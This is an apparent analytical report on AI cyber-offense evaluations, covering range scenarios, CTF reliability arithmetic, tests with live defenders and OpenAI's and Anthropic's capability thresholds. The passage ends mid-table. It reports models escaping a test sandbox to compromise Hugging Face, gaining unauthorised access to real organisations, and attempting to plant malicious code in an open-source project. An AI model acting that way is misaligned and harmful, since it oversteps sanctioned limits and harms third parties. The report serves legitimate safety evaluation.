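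GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first model in this table to finish any scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* mentions "some completed CyScenarioBench scenarios" without a count, but OpenAI later gave one in its card for GPT-5.5. An average of 9% is low but probably a real improvement on zero. If Irregular had run each of 11 scenarios only three times, a model with a true average of 9% would fail all 33 runs only about 4% of the time.

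Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved every atomic task, and OpenAI adds that GPT-5.4 had failed three of them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports little further change. Like GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 medium and hard atomic tasks at least once. Both models solved 7 of 11 scenarios, but Sol solved one that GPT-5.5 had not, so it must have failed one that GPT-5.5 had solved.

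GPT-5.4 Thinking may not have been the first model to complete a scenario. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the scenarios and that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed "stronger end-to-end performance" on them. This suggests that each of those three models solved at least one. The zero in the table doesn't contradict this, because it is for GPT-5.2-Codex, a different model from GPT-5.2. If so, Gemini 3.1 Pro also completed a multi-stage attack, which Google's model card doesn't report. But Irregular gives no counts, and "stronger" could refer to partial progress.

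### Where the series is not like for like

The early atomic scores are hard to compare with the later ones because Irregular changed the run length, the task selection and the software around the model.

GPT-5 had 50 turns per challenge in August 2025, while OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2-Codex had up to 1,000, which should have raised its scores. The choice of tasks should have lowered them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17 of 18 easy challenges but only 9 of the other 23 (17 medium and 6 hard). Irregular then dropped the easy challenges for GPT-5.2-Codex, which still scored 79% on network attacks, compared with 37% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

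The model may account for only part of this jump. On OpenAI's own range, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did slightly better than GPT-5.2-Codex. Irregular also had not made full use of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's ability to keep working after its memory fills up, but it switched on the equivalent feature for GPT-5.2-Codex. The fall from 49% to 37% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is also weak evidence of a decline, because GPT-5 solved only three more challenges when Irregular compared the two models on the same 41.

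The software around the model also affects its score. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding tool, with web search, and restarted the model when it gave up early. It scored 86% on network attacks, compared with 79% for GPT-5.2-Codex in its first test. For comparison, Irregular reran two older models in its own software, and OpenAI published the results. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 68%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100%. The apparent 7-point rise from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex is smaller than the 11-point difference between the two tests of GPT-5.2-Codex, and Irregular judged GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to both GPT-5.2 models.

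The scenario scores rose by much more than this. The best comparison is between the last two models, because Irregular published new figures for GPT-5.6 Sol beside those for GPT-6 Astra. Sol's new atomic scores were 4 to 6 points lower than in July, but its scenario average hardly moved, at 27%. Astra's average was more than double that. Irregular had 11 scenarios in July and 10 in September, but removing one can't explain a difference that large.

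### Evidence from AISI and OpenAI

AISI also tests the same models on single tasks and whole attacks. In AISI's April 2026 evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level CTFs, which no model could complete before April 2025. The same version completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each CTF attempt, half its limit for The Last Ones.

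OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 contains AISI's results for two more models:

| Model | Expert CTFs, success per attempt | Expert CTFs, at least one success in 5 | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% (± 19.2) | 71.4% (± 19.8) | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% (± 15.9) | 90.5% (± 12.9) | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 73% | – | 3 of 10 |

The card's count for GPT-5.5 is 1 in 10, lower than the 2 in 10 and 3 in 10 mentioned earlier, so this model now has three published counts.

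The gap remains even when the single tasks are long. Six of AISI's tasks would take an expert at least eight hours, and the longest would take 12. AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, with only 2.5 million tokens per task. Even the newer version of the model failed 4 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which AISI estimates at 20 hours. The total amount of work doesn't explain this difference well, since 20 hours isn't much more than 12. But AISI cautions that time is an imperfect guide to difficulty, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly.

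OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.3-Codex show the reverse pattern, with progress only on whole scenarios. The model matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional-level CTFs, which test single tasks, but passed 12 of 15 range scenarios, up from the older model's 8. This could mean that chaining steps is a separate skill that improved on its own.

The scoring could also produce this pattern. OpenAI scores these CTFs by pass@12. A model that solves a CTF on half its tries and one that solves it on 90% would both score over 99.9% on it. In a chain of ten such tasks with one try at each, the first model would finish about once in 1,000 runs and the second about once in three. More reliable single steps can therefore sharply raise the completion rate for whole scenarios while the CTF score stays flat.

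### The arithmetic of a 32-step chain

Part of the gap may come from small failure rates multiplying across steps, and part from an extra difficulty in joining steps together. In the simplest model, all 32 steps of The Last Ones are equally hard and independent, and a run ends at the first failure. If p is the success rate per step, the chance of finishing is p³², which is 19% when p is 95% and 52% when p is 98%.

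Reversing the calculation gives the success rate per step. Completing 3 of 10 runs implies about 96.3% (0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963), and completing 6 of 10 implies about 98.4%. By this calculation, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed twice as many runs as the earlier version with a per-step success rate about two percentage points higher.

These percentages depend on how AISI divided the chain. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones. Over nine milestones, 3 completions in 10 imply a success rate of about 87% per milestone, and 6 in 10 imply about 94%.

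In this model, a run completes at least k steps with probability pᵏ, so the average number of completed steps is p + p² + … + p³², which equals p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p). At 96.3% per step this is about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. The difference is larger among the failed runs, which stopped after about 18 steps on average, compared with a predicted average of about 12.

Seven failed runs is a small sample, and they would get that far by chance about 6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 deviated in the same direction. If all steps were equally hard, its average of 16 steps would correspond to a completion rate of about 22%. It completed none of its ten runs, which would happen about 9% of the time at that rate. Each result is weak evidence, but together they suggest that failures aren't spread evenly across steps. Models probably get through many easy steps and then stop at a few hard ones.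 GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which is consistent with this pattern.

AISI's CTF results show unevenness more directly. If GPT-5.4 had a 52.4% chance on every expert-level task, it would solve about 98% of them at least once in five attempts. It solved 71.4%, so it could do some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

A chain with a few hard steps fits the range results well. A model that always succeeds at 28 of the 32 steps and has a 74% chance at each of the other four would finish 30% of its runs. If the hard steps were steps 12, 19, 23 and 28, it would also complete about 22 steps on average, as Mythos Preview did. Many other arrangements would fit equally well.

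That 74% is almost the same as Mythos Preview's 73% on expert-level CTFs. At that rate, Mythos Preview would complete a chain of four such CTFs about 28% of the time (0.73⁴), close to the observed 3 in 10. The same calculation gives 20% for GPT-5.5, the middle of its three published counts, and 8% for GPT-5.4, which is consistent with no completions in ten attempts. The match may be partly luck, because the CTF scores have wide margins of error and there were few range attempts.

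Still, AISI's results for these three models can be explained without any special weakness at chaining steps. A model that fails a quarter of its attempts at hard tasks will usually fail when it has to do four of them in a row. The 32 steps also can't all be as hard as an expert-level CTF, because with one try at each, Mythos Preview would finish about 1 run in 24,000. With three independent tries at each step, it would finish about 53% of runs, so the ability to recover from a failure can matter as much as skill at the first attempt.

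Irregular's results are harder to explain by multiplying task success rates alone. If a scenario were only a chain of ten network attack tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex, at 86% per task, would finish it about 22% of the time, but it finished no scenarios. That would be unsurprising only if the scenarios had many more tasks, or harder ones. Evasion could account for some of the difficulty, since the model succeeded in only 53% of its evasion attempts. But evasion scores have barely changed since then, while the scenario average has risen from zero to 59%, so a lack of skill at evasion can't have been the main obstacle.

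GLM-5.2's results are perhaps the best evidence that chaining steps together is a separate skill from completing them individually. Irregular found its technical depth on single tasks comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it did worse than all three on scenarios, often completing the first stage and failing to build on it. Irregular also found it less reliable than the other models, which alone would greatly reduce its success on scenarios because the chances of success at each step multiply. Both explanations probably contribute.

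### Solving a scenario at least once

On this measure, the gap has nearly closed for the best OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10 scenarios (90%) and 20 of 22 atomic tasks (91%) at least once. The two atomic tasks it missed must have been evasion tasks, because it succeeded in every attempt in the other two groups. On OpenAI's range, GPT-5.5 had already passed 14 of 15 scenarios in the spring, including EDR Evasion and Leaked Token, and failed only CA/DNS Hijacking.

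Unreliable models can score well on this measure. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved almost half of Irregular's scenarios at least once but failed 91% of its attempts.

### Solving it reliably

A model's average success rate across scenarios depends on how many scenarios it can solve at all and how often it solves those. If every scenario has equal weight, dividing the average by the share of scenarios solved gives the model's success rate on the scenarios it can solve. That rate was about 20% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 41% for GPT-5.5, 44% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66% for GPT-6 Astra.

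Most of Astra's gain over earlier models is in reliability, since earlier OpenAI models had already solved eight of the nine scenarios it solved. Reliability also makes attacks cheaper. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the cost per successful scenario fell by a factor of 2.7 while the average success rate rose by a factor of 2.9, which suggests that each run cost about as much as before but succeeded more often.

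A gap remains, since Astra fails about a third of its attempts at scenarios it can solve but none of its attempts at network attack tasks. But whole operations are no longer always less reliable than single skills. Astra's average on scenarios is higher than its 52% on evasion, the one group of atomic tasks where OpenAI's models have made little progress since late 2025. Astra's reliability also varies a lot between networks, since it finished every uninterrupted run on AISI's Zero Energy range.

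### Solving unfamiliar scenarios

Success on one set of scenarios can be a poor predictor of success on another. In the same month, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's range and solved none in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. OpenAI's more generous scoring can't explain this, because Irregular would have reported even a single success. Irregular's scenarios must have been much harder for the model, or hard in ways that OpenAI's were not.

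Irregular keeps its scenarios private and doesn't base them on published challenges, so Astra's 9 of 10 is fairly good evidence that it can handle a new network. Zero Energy, which has no planted route, supports the same conclusion.

Models succeed less often when the flaw may be unknown. Irregular's newest test, FrontierCyber, gives the model a security objective on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, without planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the highest difficulty band. These challenges don't test movement through a network, but they show that a model that completes most of Irregular's simulated operations can still fail at a single step on a real product.

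## Do these solves carry over to defended or real networks?

In 2026, models under test broke into several real systems, most of them weakly protected where the models got in. Skill on cyber ranges therefore carries over to some poorly defended systems. There is much less evidence that it carries over to well-defended ones. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got through a hardened range with automated protection, but nobody was on duty to stop them. In experiments with live AI defenders, the older Claude Opus 4.6 often failed.

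### What the ranges leave out

After Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, AISI wrote that its ranges lacked "active defenders and defensive tooling" and did not penalize models for actions that would set off alerts. It limited its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" where the attacker already has access. AISI described the ranges in May as "small, undefended enterprise networks" and still listed the same omissions in July.

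Active defenders can disconnect a captured machine or change a stolen password. On a range without them, everything the attacker has learned stays true, and it can work for many hours without losing access. Defensive tools block some well-known attack programs, so an attack that works on a range that lacks them may need changes before it works on a company's machines.

The lack of a penalty for alerts may matter most, because it means failed attempts have almost no consequences. Suppose each noisy action has a 2% chance of alerting a defender who then ends the attack. An attacker that needs 50 such actions would finish about 36% of the time, and one that needs 200 would finish about 2% of the time. On a range without penalties, both could finish every run. But a model on such a range has no reason to be quiet, so a noisy run doesn't show that the model couldn't be quieter if it had to be.

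Ranges are also much tidier than networks in use. Help Net Security reports that AISI's caveats about Zero Energy include the absence of real users, cloud identity services and old leftover systems. In a real network, irrelevant machines and accounts can hide the route to the objective. However, a forgotten server can also be an easy way in, so leaving out old systems could make a range harder than a real network.

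### Tests with automated protection

OpenAI's EDR Evasion scenario restores a penalty for triggering alerts. GPT-5.3-Codex failed it, but GPT-5.5 later passed. Evasion was also GPT-6 Astra's weak point on Irregular's atomic tasks, with a 52% success rate. If a real attack had to get past two such obstacles and ended at the first detection, a model with that success rate would get past both about 27% of the time.

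Zero Energy combined security software with other protections, such as encrypted or signed internal traffic, and both Astra models still completed it reliably. This is the best evidence that good configuration and automated protection don't reliably stop the newest models.

Several conditions besides the misconfigured router favoured the attacker. No security team watched the range, and no person or AI responded to the attack. AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards login secrets, because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI did not measure how much each condition helped.

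Other limits held the models back, and AISI noted that better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned that it doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

Success against one security product may also not carry over to another. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes leading commercial products as black boxes in which AI components make decisions alongside the customer's own rules. These decisions differ between vendors, so a range with one product installed represents only some of the networks that use such software.

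*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for models on a Windows network with endpoint protection and several subnets. The models attempted two lateral-movement scenarios, divided into nine and ten tasks. They worked fully autonomously, wrote a plan first, or followed an expert's plan. They completed the most tasks with the expert's plan, but failed often in all three conditions.

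This result provides little evidence about the effect of defences. It is more relevant to reliability on long attacks than to evading detection, because Mamun and colleagues attribute the failures largely to fragile commands, an unstable environment and mistakes with credentials. In the simpler scenario, the model also starts with privileged access, and its first task is to switch off the protection on a machine.

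### Ranges with live AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, had Claude Opus 4.6 attack the same networks with and without an active defender. The model had standard security tools and an entry point, but no network map or tactical guidance. An operator occasionally told it to continue when it paused.

Some of the networks came from MHBench, the test suite from the Incalmo study. Without a defender, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags across eight of these networks in one-hour sessions. It captured every flag on four small and medium networks. These results partly fill a gap in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6.

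The other two networks were private exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that trains military, government and business clients. One represents a technology company, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency. In both exercises, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had a full map of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring systems. The defending model was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers.

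| Network | Defender | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Small Equifax simulation, 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| Small Equifax simulation | On one machine | 4 of 6 flags |
| Small Equifax simulation | On every machine, or one in control of all machines | 0 of 6 flags |
| MHBench company, 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| MHBench company | On one machine | 18–21 of 30 flags |
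| MHBench company | On every machine, or one in control of all machines | 0 of 30 flags |
| Technology company, about 20 machines | None | 11 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 6 machines in 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 machines in 4 hours 45 minutes |
| Two organisations, about 15 machines | None | Full control of both after about 48 hours in total |
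| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | No machines in 6 hours 53 minutes |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | No machines in 4 hours 39 minutes |

The zeros on the MHBench networks probably overstate how well a defender could protect a real company. On the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked traffic so broadly that the attacker couldn't reach any server. The test didn't require them to keep a business running, but a real company's customers and staff need to reach some of its servers.

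The defended runs in the two-organisation exercise were too short to show whether the attacker would still have failed with 48 hours. Without a defender, it had needed about that long, over several sessions, to win, and it had captured only three machines in its first session, which lasted just over four hours. The Opus 4.6 defender detected the attack within 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ended both defended runs in under seven hours because the attacker had stopped making significant progress.

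It is also unclear how much alias2-mini's defence contributed when the attack on this network failed. Most of its measures were in the wrong place, and the attack failed mainly because of strong passwords and other existing protections. But Opus 4.6 eventually got past those protections in the undefended sessions.

At the technology company, the Opus 4.6 defender roughly tripled the time the attacker needed, but the attacker still took control of the company's Windows accounts. The defender had changed many passwords but left its monitoring system poorly protected, which allowed the attacker to recover. A defender with a head start can therefore still lose to an equally capable attacker because of a single oversight.

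The study's headline claim that defenders reduced attacker success to 0–55% fits the most effective defences but not all the results. With a defender on only one machine, the attacker still captured 60–70% of the flags, and when alias2-mini defended the technology company, the attacker did as well as with no defender. Each defended setting on the two private exercises had only one run, and some of the authors work for companies that sell security products or ranges.

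The results still support AISI's warning that an active defender can change the outcome. But the Astra models are much stronger attackers than Opus 4.6, and none of the evaluations described here tested a model that strong against a defender who responds during the attack.

### AISI's own cloud platform

One test came closer to a real network. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of the institute's research platform. The copy had no real data or production users, but its defences were identical to the live platform's. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data.

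The models found a five-step route to other users' data that AISI had not planted. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. AISI found the route both with an autonomous agent and with a security researcher approving each action, so the discovery didn't depend on human help.

A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system correctly flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials, but AISI does not describe anyone using these alerts to stop the agent. The exercise therefore tested detection but not response. It shows that models can find and chain together unknown weaknesses on a real, monitored system, at least when they start as a trusted user.

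### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Models also reached systems that nobody had authorised them to attack. These incidents began with models trying to complete a test, whereas human operators chose the targets in the 2025 espionage campaign.

The most serious known case happened in July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype broke out of a test environment that OpenAI describes as highly isolated. They then compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained test solutions from its production database. The models used previously unknown flaws, without access to the source code.

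Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the activity. OpenAI says its own security team also noticed an anomaly internally. But the models had already reached the database, so detection limited the intrusion without preventing it.

OpenAI concluded that the abilities AISI had measured on its ranges "do apply in real-world settings". This is fair as a claim about what is possible. In the incident, the models crossed several machines in OpenAI's own environment before they reached the internet, which is the kind of movement that ranges test. They also had to find new flaws, which a range with planted weaknesses does not test much.

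The incident can't provide a success rate, partly because a failed attack on another company would have been less likely to come to light. Several models also took part, so it isn't comparable to one model's attempt at a range.

### Anthropic's three organisations

The OpenAI incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Claude had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Irregular's test environment connected.

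In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second, code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then reached more of that company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model compromised a company's internet-facing application.

The models got in at weakly protected points. Anthropic says that Claude used basic techniques and did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. These cases are good evidence that models can exploit ordinary weaknesses outside a range, but they don't show whether models can get past an alert defender.

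Six runs out of 141,006 is not a success rate either, because most of the runs presumably never attacked a real system. In the third incident, however, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it compromised one. An attacker that can search this widely can succeed by finding one company with an easy weakness, even if it can't break into a typical one.

OpenAI's models caused a similar incident in Irregular's environment. OpenAI reports that one model exploited a basic flaw in a real website and used credentials it found to operate the site. The model had mistaken the site for part of the test. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other labs, but OpenAI does not name those labs or describe the affected systems, so its account is no evidence of whether Gemini reached real companies.

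### AISI's runs with internet access

AISI deliberately allowed internet access in the evaluation that led to its own incident. It ran seven models 122 times on two ranges and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The most serious attempts failed. In one, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. Some other actions had limited effects on real services, but AISI found no resulting harm.

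These failures show that human caution can stop a model, although AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases. They are weak evidence about network defences, because the models targeted people and public services and were not trying to cross a company's network.

During the incident, one agent left accounts and other resources online, and later agents found and used them. The runs in this evaluation were therefore not fully independent, although the usual formulas for interpreting repeated range attempts assume that they are. AISI did not report this problem for the completions of The Last Ones in April and May, but it said in its incident report that it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

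### Weakly defended and well-defended systems

There is now direct evidence that the skills models show on cyber ranges transfer to some weakly defended real systems. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI exploited basic weaknesses in systems that weren't built for the tests, and at least some of the owners didn't notice. The evidence doesn't establish how often such attacks would succeed, or how many of these models could carry out a long intrusion after getting in.

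The claim about well-defended systems is harder to judge because "well-defended" can mean hardened, with few weaknesses, or monitored, with people or software that respond to an attack. The Astra models' results on Zero Energy are strong evidence of progress against hardened networks. The Hugging Face incident shows that models can also get past some real defences, but it is one case, and the security team stopped the attack. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could exploit new flaws in widely used products, but that its successes "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

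There is no good evidence yet that a model can reliably complete an intrusion while a capable security team tries to stop it. The models' slowness could be a large part of the difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, while the Opus 4.6 defender noticed an attacker after about half an hour on one network and about two hours on the other. A quieter attacker might go unnoticed for longer, but it would have to stay hidden for most of a day or work much faster.

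An organisation can also be well defended overall but have one weak point. Mythos 5 got into a security company because one of the company's scanners trusted software it should not have. An attacker that finds such a gap may never have to get past the organisation's stronger defences.

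## How did the developers describe the change, and do the results bear them out?

The developers' descriptions mostly matched their own figures, though they sometimes understated or overstated the change. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, which was a fair reading of mixed evidence. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too reassuring about what attackers could do with Claude, because the tests behind it left out the tools that attackers build. Its card for Claude Opus 4.6 exaggerated how far the model's abilities exceeded what Anthropic's tests could measure. Cyber range results supported several of these decisions but were rarely decisive.

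### What OpenAI means by High

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the capability levels at which OpenAI adds safeguards. It classes a model as High in cybersecurity if the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Range tests mainly provide evidence about the first of these, although OpenAI's own range is not hardened.

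OpenAI studied past incidents that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying an attack through to its goal, and working consistently. It tests the first with professional-level CTFs, the second with the cyber range, and the third with CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. In CVE-Bench, the model has to find and exploit each flaw without access to the application's source code or a description of the flaw.

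Excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so the tests can rule out High but not confirm it. OpenAI did not say until February 2026 what it would do with a model that excels on all three.

| Model | CTFs | CVE-Bench | Range scenarios passed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Below OpenAI's threshold | Below threshold | 6 of 8 | Not High |
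| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | OpenAI's best result to date | 87%, below threshold | 8 of 11 | Not High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex | 90%, above threshold | 12 of 15 | Treated as High |

### Two models held below High

The range results do not seem to be why OpenAI rated either of the first two models below High. In November, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short on the CTFs and on CVE-Bench, but did not say that it fell short on the range. In December, the only reason OpenAI gave for rating GPT-5.2-Codex below High was a lack of consistency. The table of tests in both cards listed the range with the CTFs, under finding and exploiting flaws. In February, OpenAI moved the range to "End-to-end cyber operations".

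Consistency is a sensible requirement, since an attacker who wants to hit many targets needs to succeed reliably. But OpenAI measured it with CVE-Bench, which covers single web applications and which OpenAI itself calls a limited measure of overall cyber risk. On the range, the test closest to a real operation, OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. A rough success rate from those trials would have been a better measure, but OpenAI published only whether the model passed each scenario.

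Still, the evidence supported the conclusion that neither model was High. Irregular's tests also supported it, finding that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker and that GPT-5.2-Codex completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. OpenAI predicted in both cards that its models would cross the threshold soon, and it began to treat a model as High seven weeks after the second card.

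### GPT-5.3-Codex, High as a precaution

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's "canary thresholds" on all three tests. OpenAI wrote in February that it had no definitive evidence that the model's capability was High, but it decided to apply the safeguards because it could no longer rule that out.

The change since December is less clear. The CTF result was flat. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, the score rose from 87% to 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gain is about three more successes in 102 runs. If the runs were independent, two equally good models would show a gap at least that large in more than half of such comparisons.

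OpenAI's standard for High does not allow even occasional mistakes. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of getting through ten targets without a failure, compared with about 25% for a model that succeeds 87% of the time, so neither is consistent by that standard. Little probably changes between the two scores, though a threshold between them may be convenient for making decisions.

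The large change was on the range, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex had passed 8. Consistency had been the stated obstacle, but most of the new evidence of greater capability came from the range. OpenAI featured the range results prominently in its reasoning and called the breadth of the model's successes "consistent with High cybersecurity capability".

There was also good evidence against rating the model High. GPT-5.3-Codex still completed none of Irregular's scenarios, and OpenAI's range had no defenders to disrupt an attack. "Cannot rule out" was therefore a fair description, since the evidence did not establish whether the model was High. The card went too far only in saying that the model handled an unstable connection "reliably".

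Because of this decision, OpenAI added automated monitoring of conversations and a system of strikes against accounts, and it could send some risky requests to a less capable model. Users who often relied on the riskiest legitimate functions had to verify their identity to keep using them. These measures inconvenience some security researchers, but wrongly treating a High model as harmless would be much worse.

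### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at Critical, the level above High. The original 15 range scenarios could have contributed little to that decision, because GPT-5.5 had already passed 14 of them in the spring, leaving almost no room to distinguish a Critical model from a High one.

Irregular's results were more informative. Astra completed whole scenarios about twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets. In July, OpenAI had named the same weakness as a limit of GPT-5.6 Sol. By that standard, the published evidence on intrusions in September did not yet show that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, so the label went somewhat beyond the evidence.

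The label seemed better justified in December, when Astra performed reliably on AISI's hardened range, although the conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI may also have based its decision more on Astra's ability to find flaws than on its ability to complete intrusions, in which case range results are the wrong way to judge that decision.

### Was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max tested well enough?

In November 2025, commentators criticised OpenAI over the outside testing of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The tester, Irregular, had not made full use of compaction, which lets the model continue after its working memory fills up. Critics asked why OpenAI had not waited a few more days, and why it had not reported results for a version trained to comply with harmful requests.

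They also found it odd that Irregular's results contradicted OpenAI's own. The model had improved strongly on all three of OpenAI's tests, while Irregular found it similar to GPT-5 or slightly worse. OpenAI published Irregular's scores and disclosed the problem with compaction, but it did not try to explain the contradiction.

OpenAI explained that Irregular had access to the software it needed but not enough time to experiment with it. OpenAI also ran its own tests, in which the model could fill its memory up to ten times, so Irregular's incomplete test was not the only evidence. The company's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends how to classify each model, advised OpenAI to make sure that outside testers bring out a model's full abilities. The group seems to have partly agreed with the critics.

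The criticism is right that Irregular's result is weak evidence of whether the model had progressed, because the test left out the feature thought to explain its progress. But this doesn't show that the classification was wrong, because OpenAI had rated the model below High based on two of its own tests, which it ran with the feature switched on.

Critics also objected that if a model does this well on every test and still doesn't trigger the next level, the tests must be too easy. The Safety Advisory Group recommended harder tests too, and OpenAI added them. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max then failed all four range scenarios that OpenAI introduced in February. On the range at least, the earlier tests were too easy, as the critics said, but the model had not reached the next level.

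Like OpenAI, Anthropic gave an outside tester a short time with a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week with Claude Opus 4.6, during which it used tens of millions of tokens and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The system card includes no scores from this work.

### XBOW's complaint about GPT-5

XBOW sells an AI system that searches for weaknesses in its customers' websites and software. A week after the release of GPT-5, de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, argued that OpenAI's tests had not brought out what the model could do. OpenAI had found gpt-5-thinking comparable to o3 on CTFs and unable to solve any range scenario unaided. Inside XBOW's system, GPT-5 did far better than the combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models that it replaced:

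- On XBOW's internal benchmark, the success rate rose from 55% to 79%.
- On live targets, the system broke into nearly twice as many in the same time.
- The median number of steps needed to produce a working attack fell from 24 to 17.
- In tests for one type of flaw, the share of false alarms fell from 18% to zero.

The comparison has a commercial purpose, since it presents XBOW's platform as what "unleashes" the model. The size of the gain also depends on the measure, as the system broke into nearly twice as many live targets, but its score on the internal benchmark rose by less than half, from 55% to 79%. More importantly, XBOW compared GPT-5 with a mixture of Claude and Gemini, while OpenAI had compared it with o3. De Moor and Ziegler mention that o3 had not worked well for them, but they give no figures.

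XBOW's tests cover websites, not movement through a network, so they can't show that GPT-5 would have completed more intrusions. Its platform also supplies specialised tools, teams of agents and a central coordinator that directs the search. That is much closer to Incalmo than to a command line with standard tools, and a solve with such support would not count as unassisted.

De Moor and Ziegler write that they are "not disputing" OpenAI's assessment, and they quote OpenAI's warning that its results are probably lower bounds. OpenAI's card was therefore consistent with the evidence on what it had measured. The complaint is more useful as a warning to readers that a statement that a model can't do something unaided is a poor guide to what a company or a criminal group can do after building a system around it.

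### Anthropic's cards and its missing threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to capability thresholds in some areas, such as biological weapons and automated AI research. The Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards state that the policy had no such threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic instead monitored abilities that could contribute to very large attacks.

For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic considered three dangers. Less skilled groups might carry out more high-consequence attacks, criminals might greatly increase the number of smaller attacks such as ransomware, and the most capable groups, including states, might become more dangerous. The first two require substantial automation, but the third may require less, since a skilled group could benefit from a model that handles only a small but difficult part of an attack.

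Critics can check OpenAI's judgement that a model has or hasn't reached High against the company's definition of that level. Anthropic has no comparable threshold for cyber capabilities, so outsiders have less to check. It nevertheless restricted access to Mythos Preview, its most drastic step.

Its three cards differ a lot in what they report about autonomous operations:

| Model | What Anthropic reported | Range evidence | Fit |
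|---|---|---|---|
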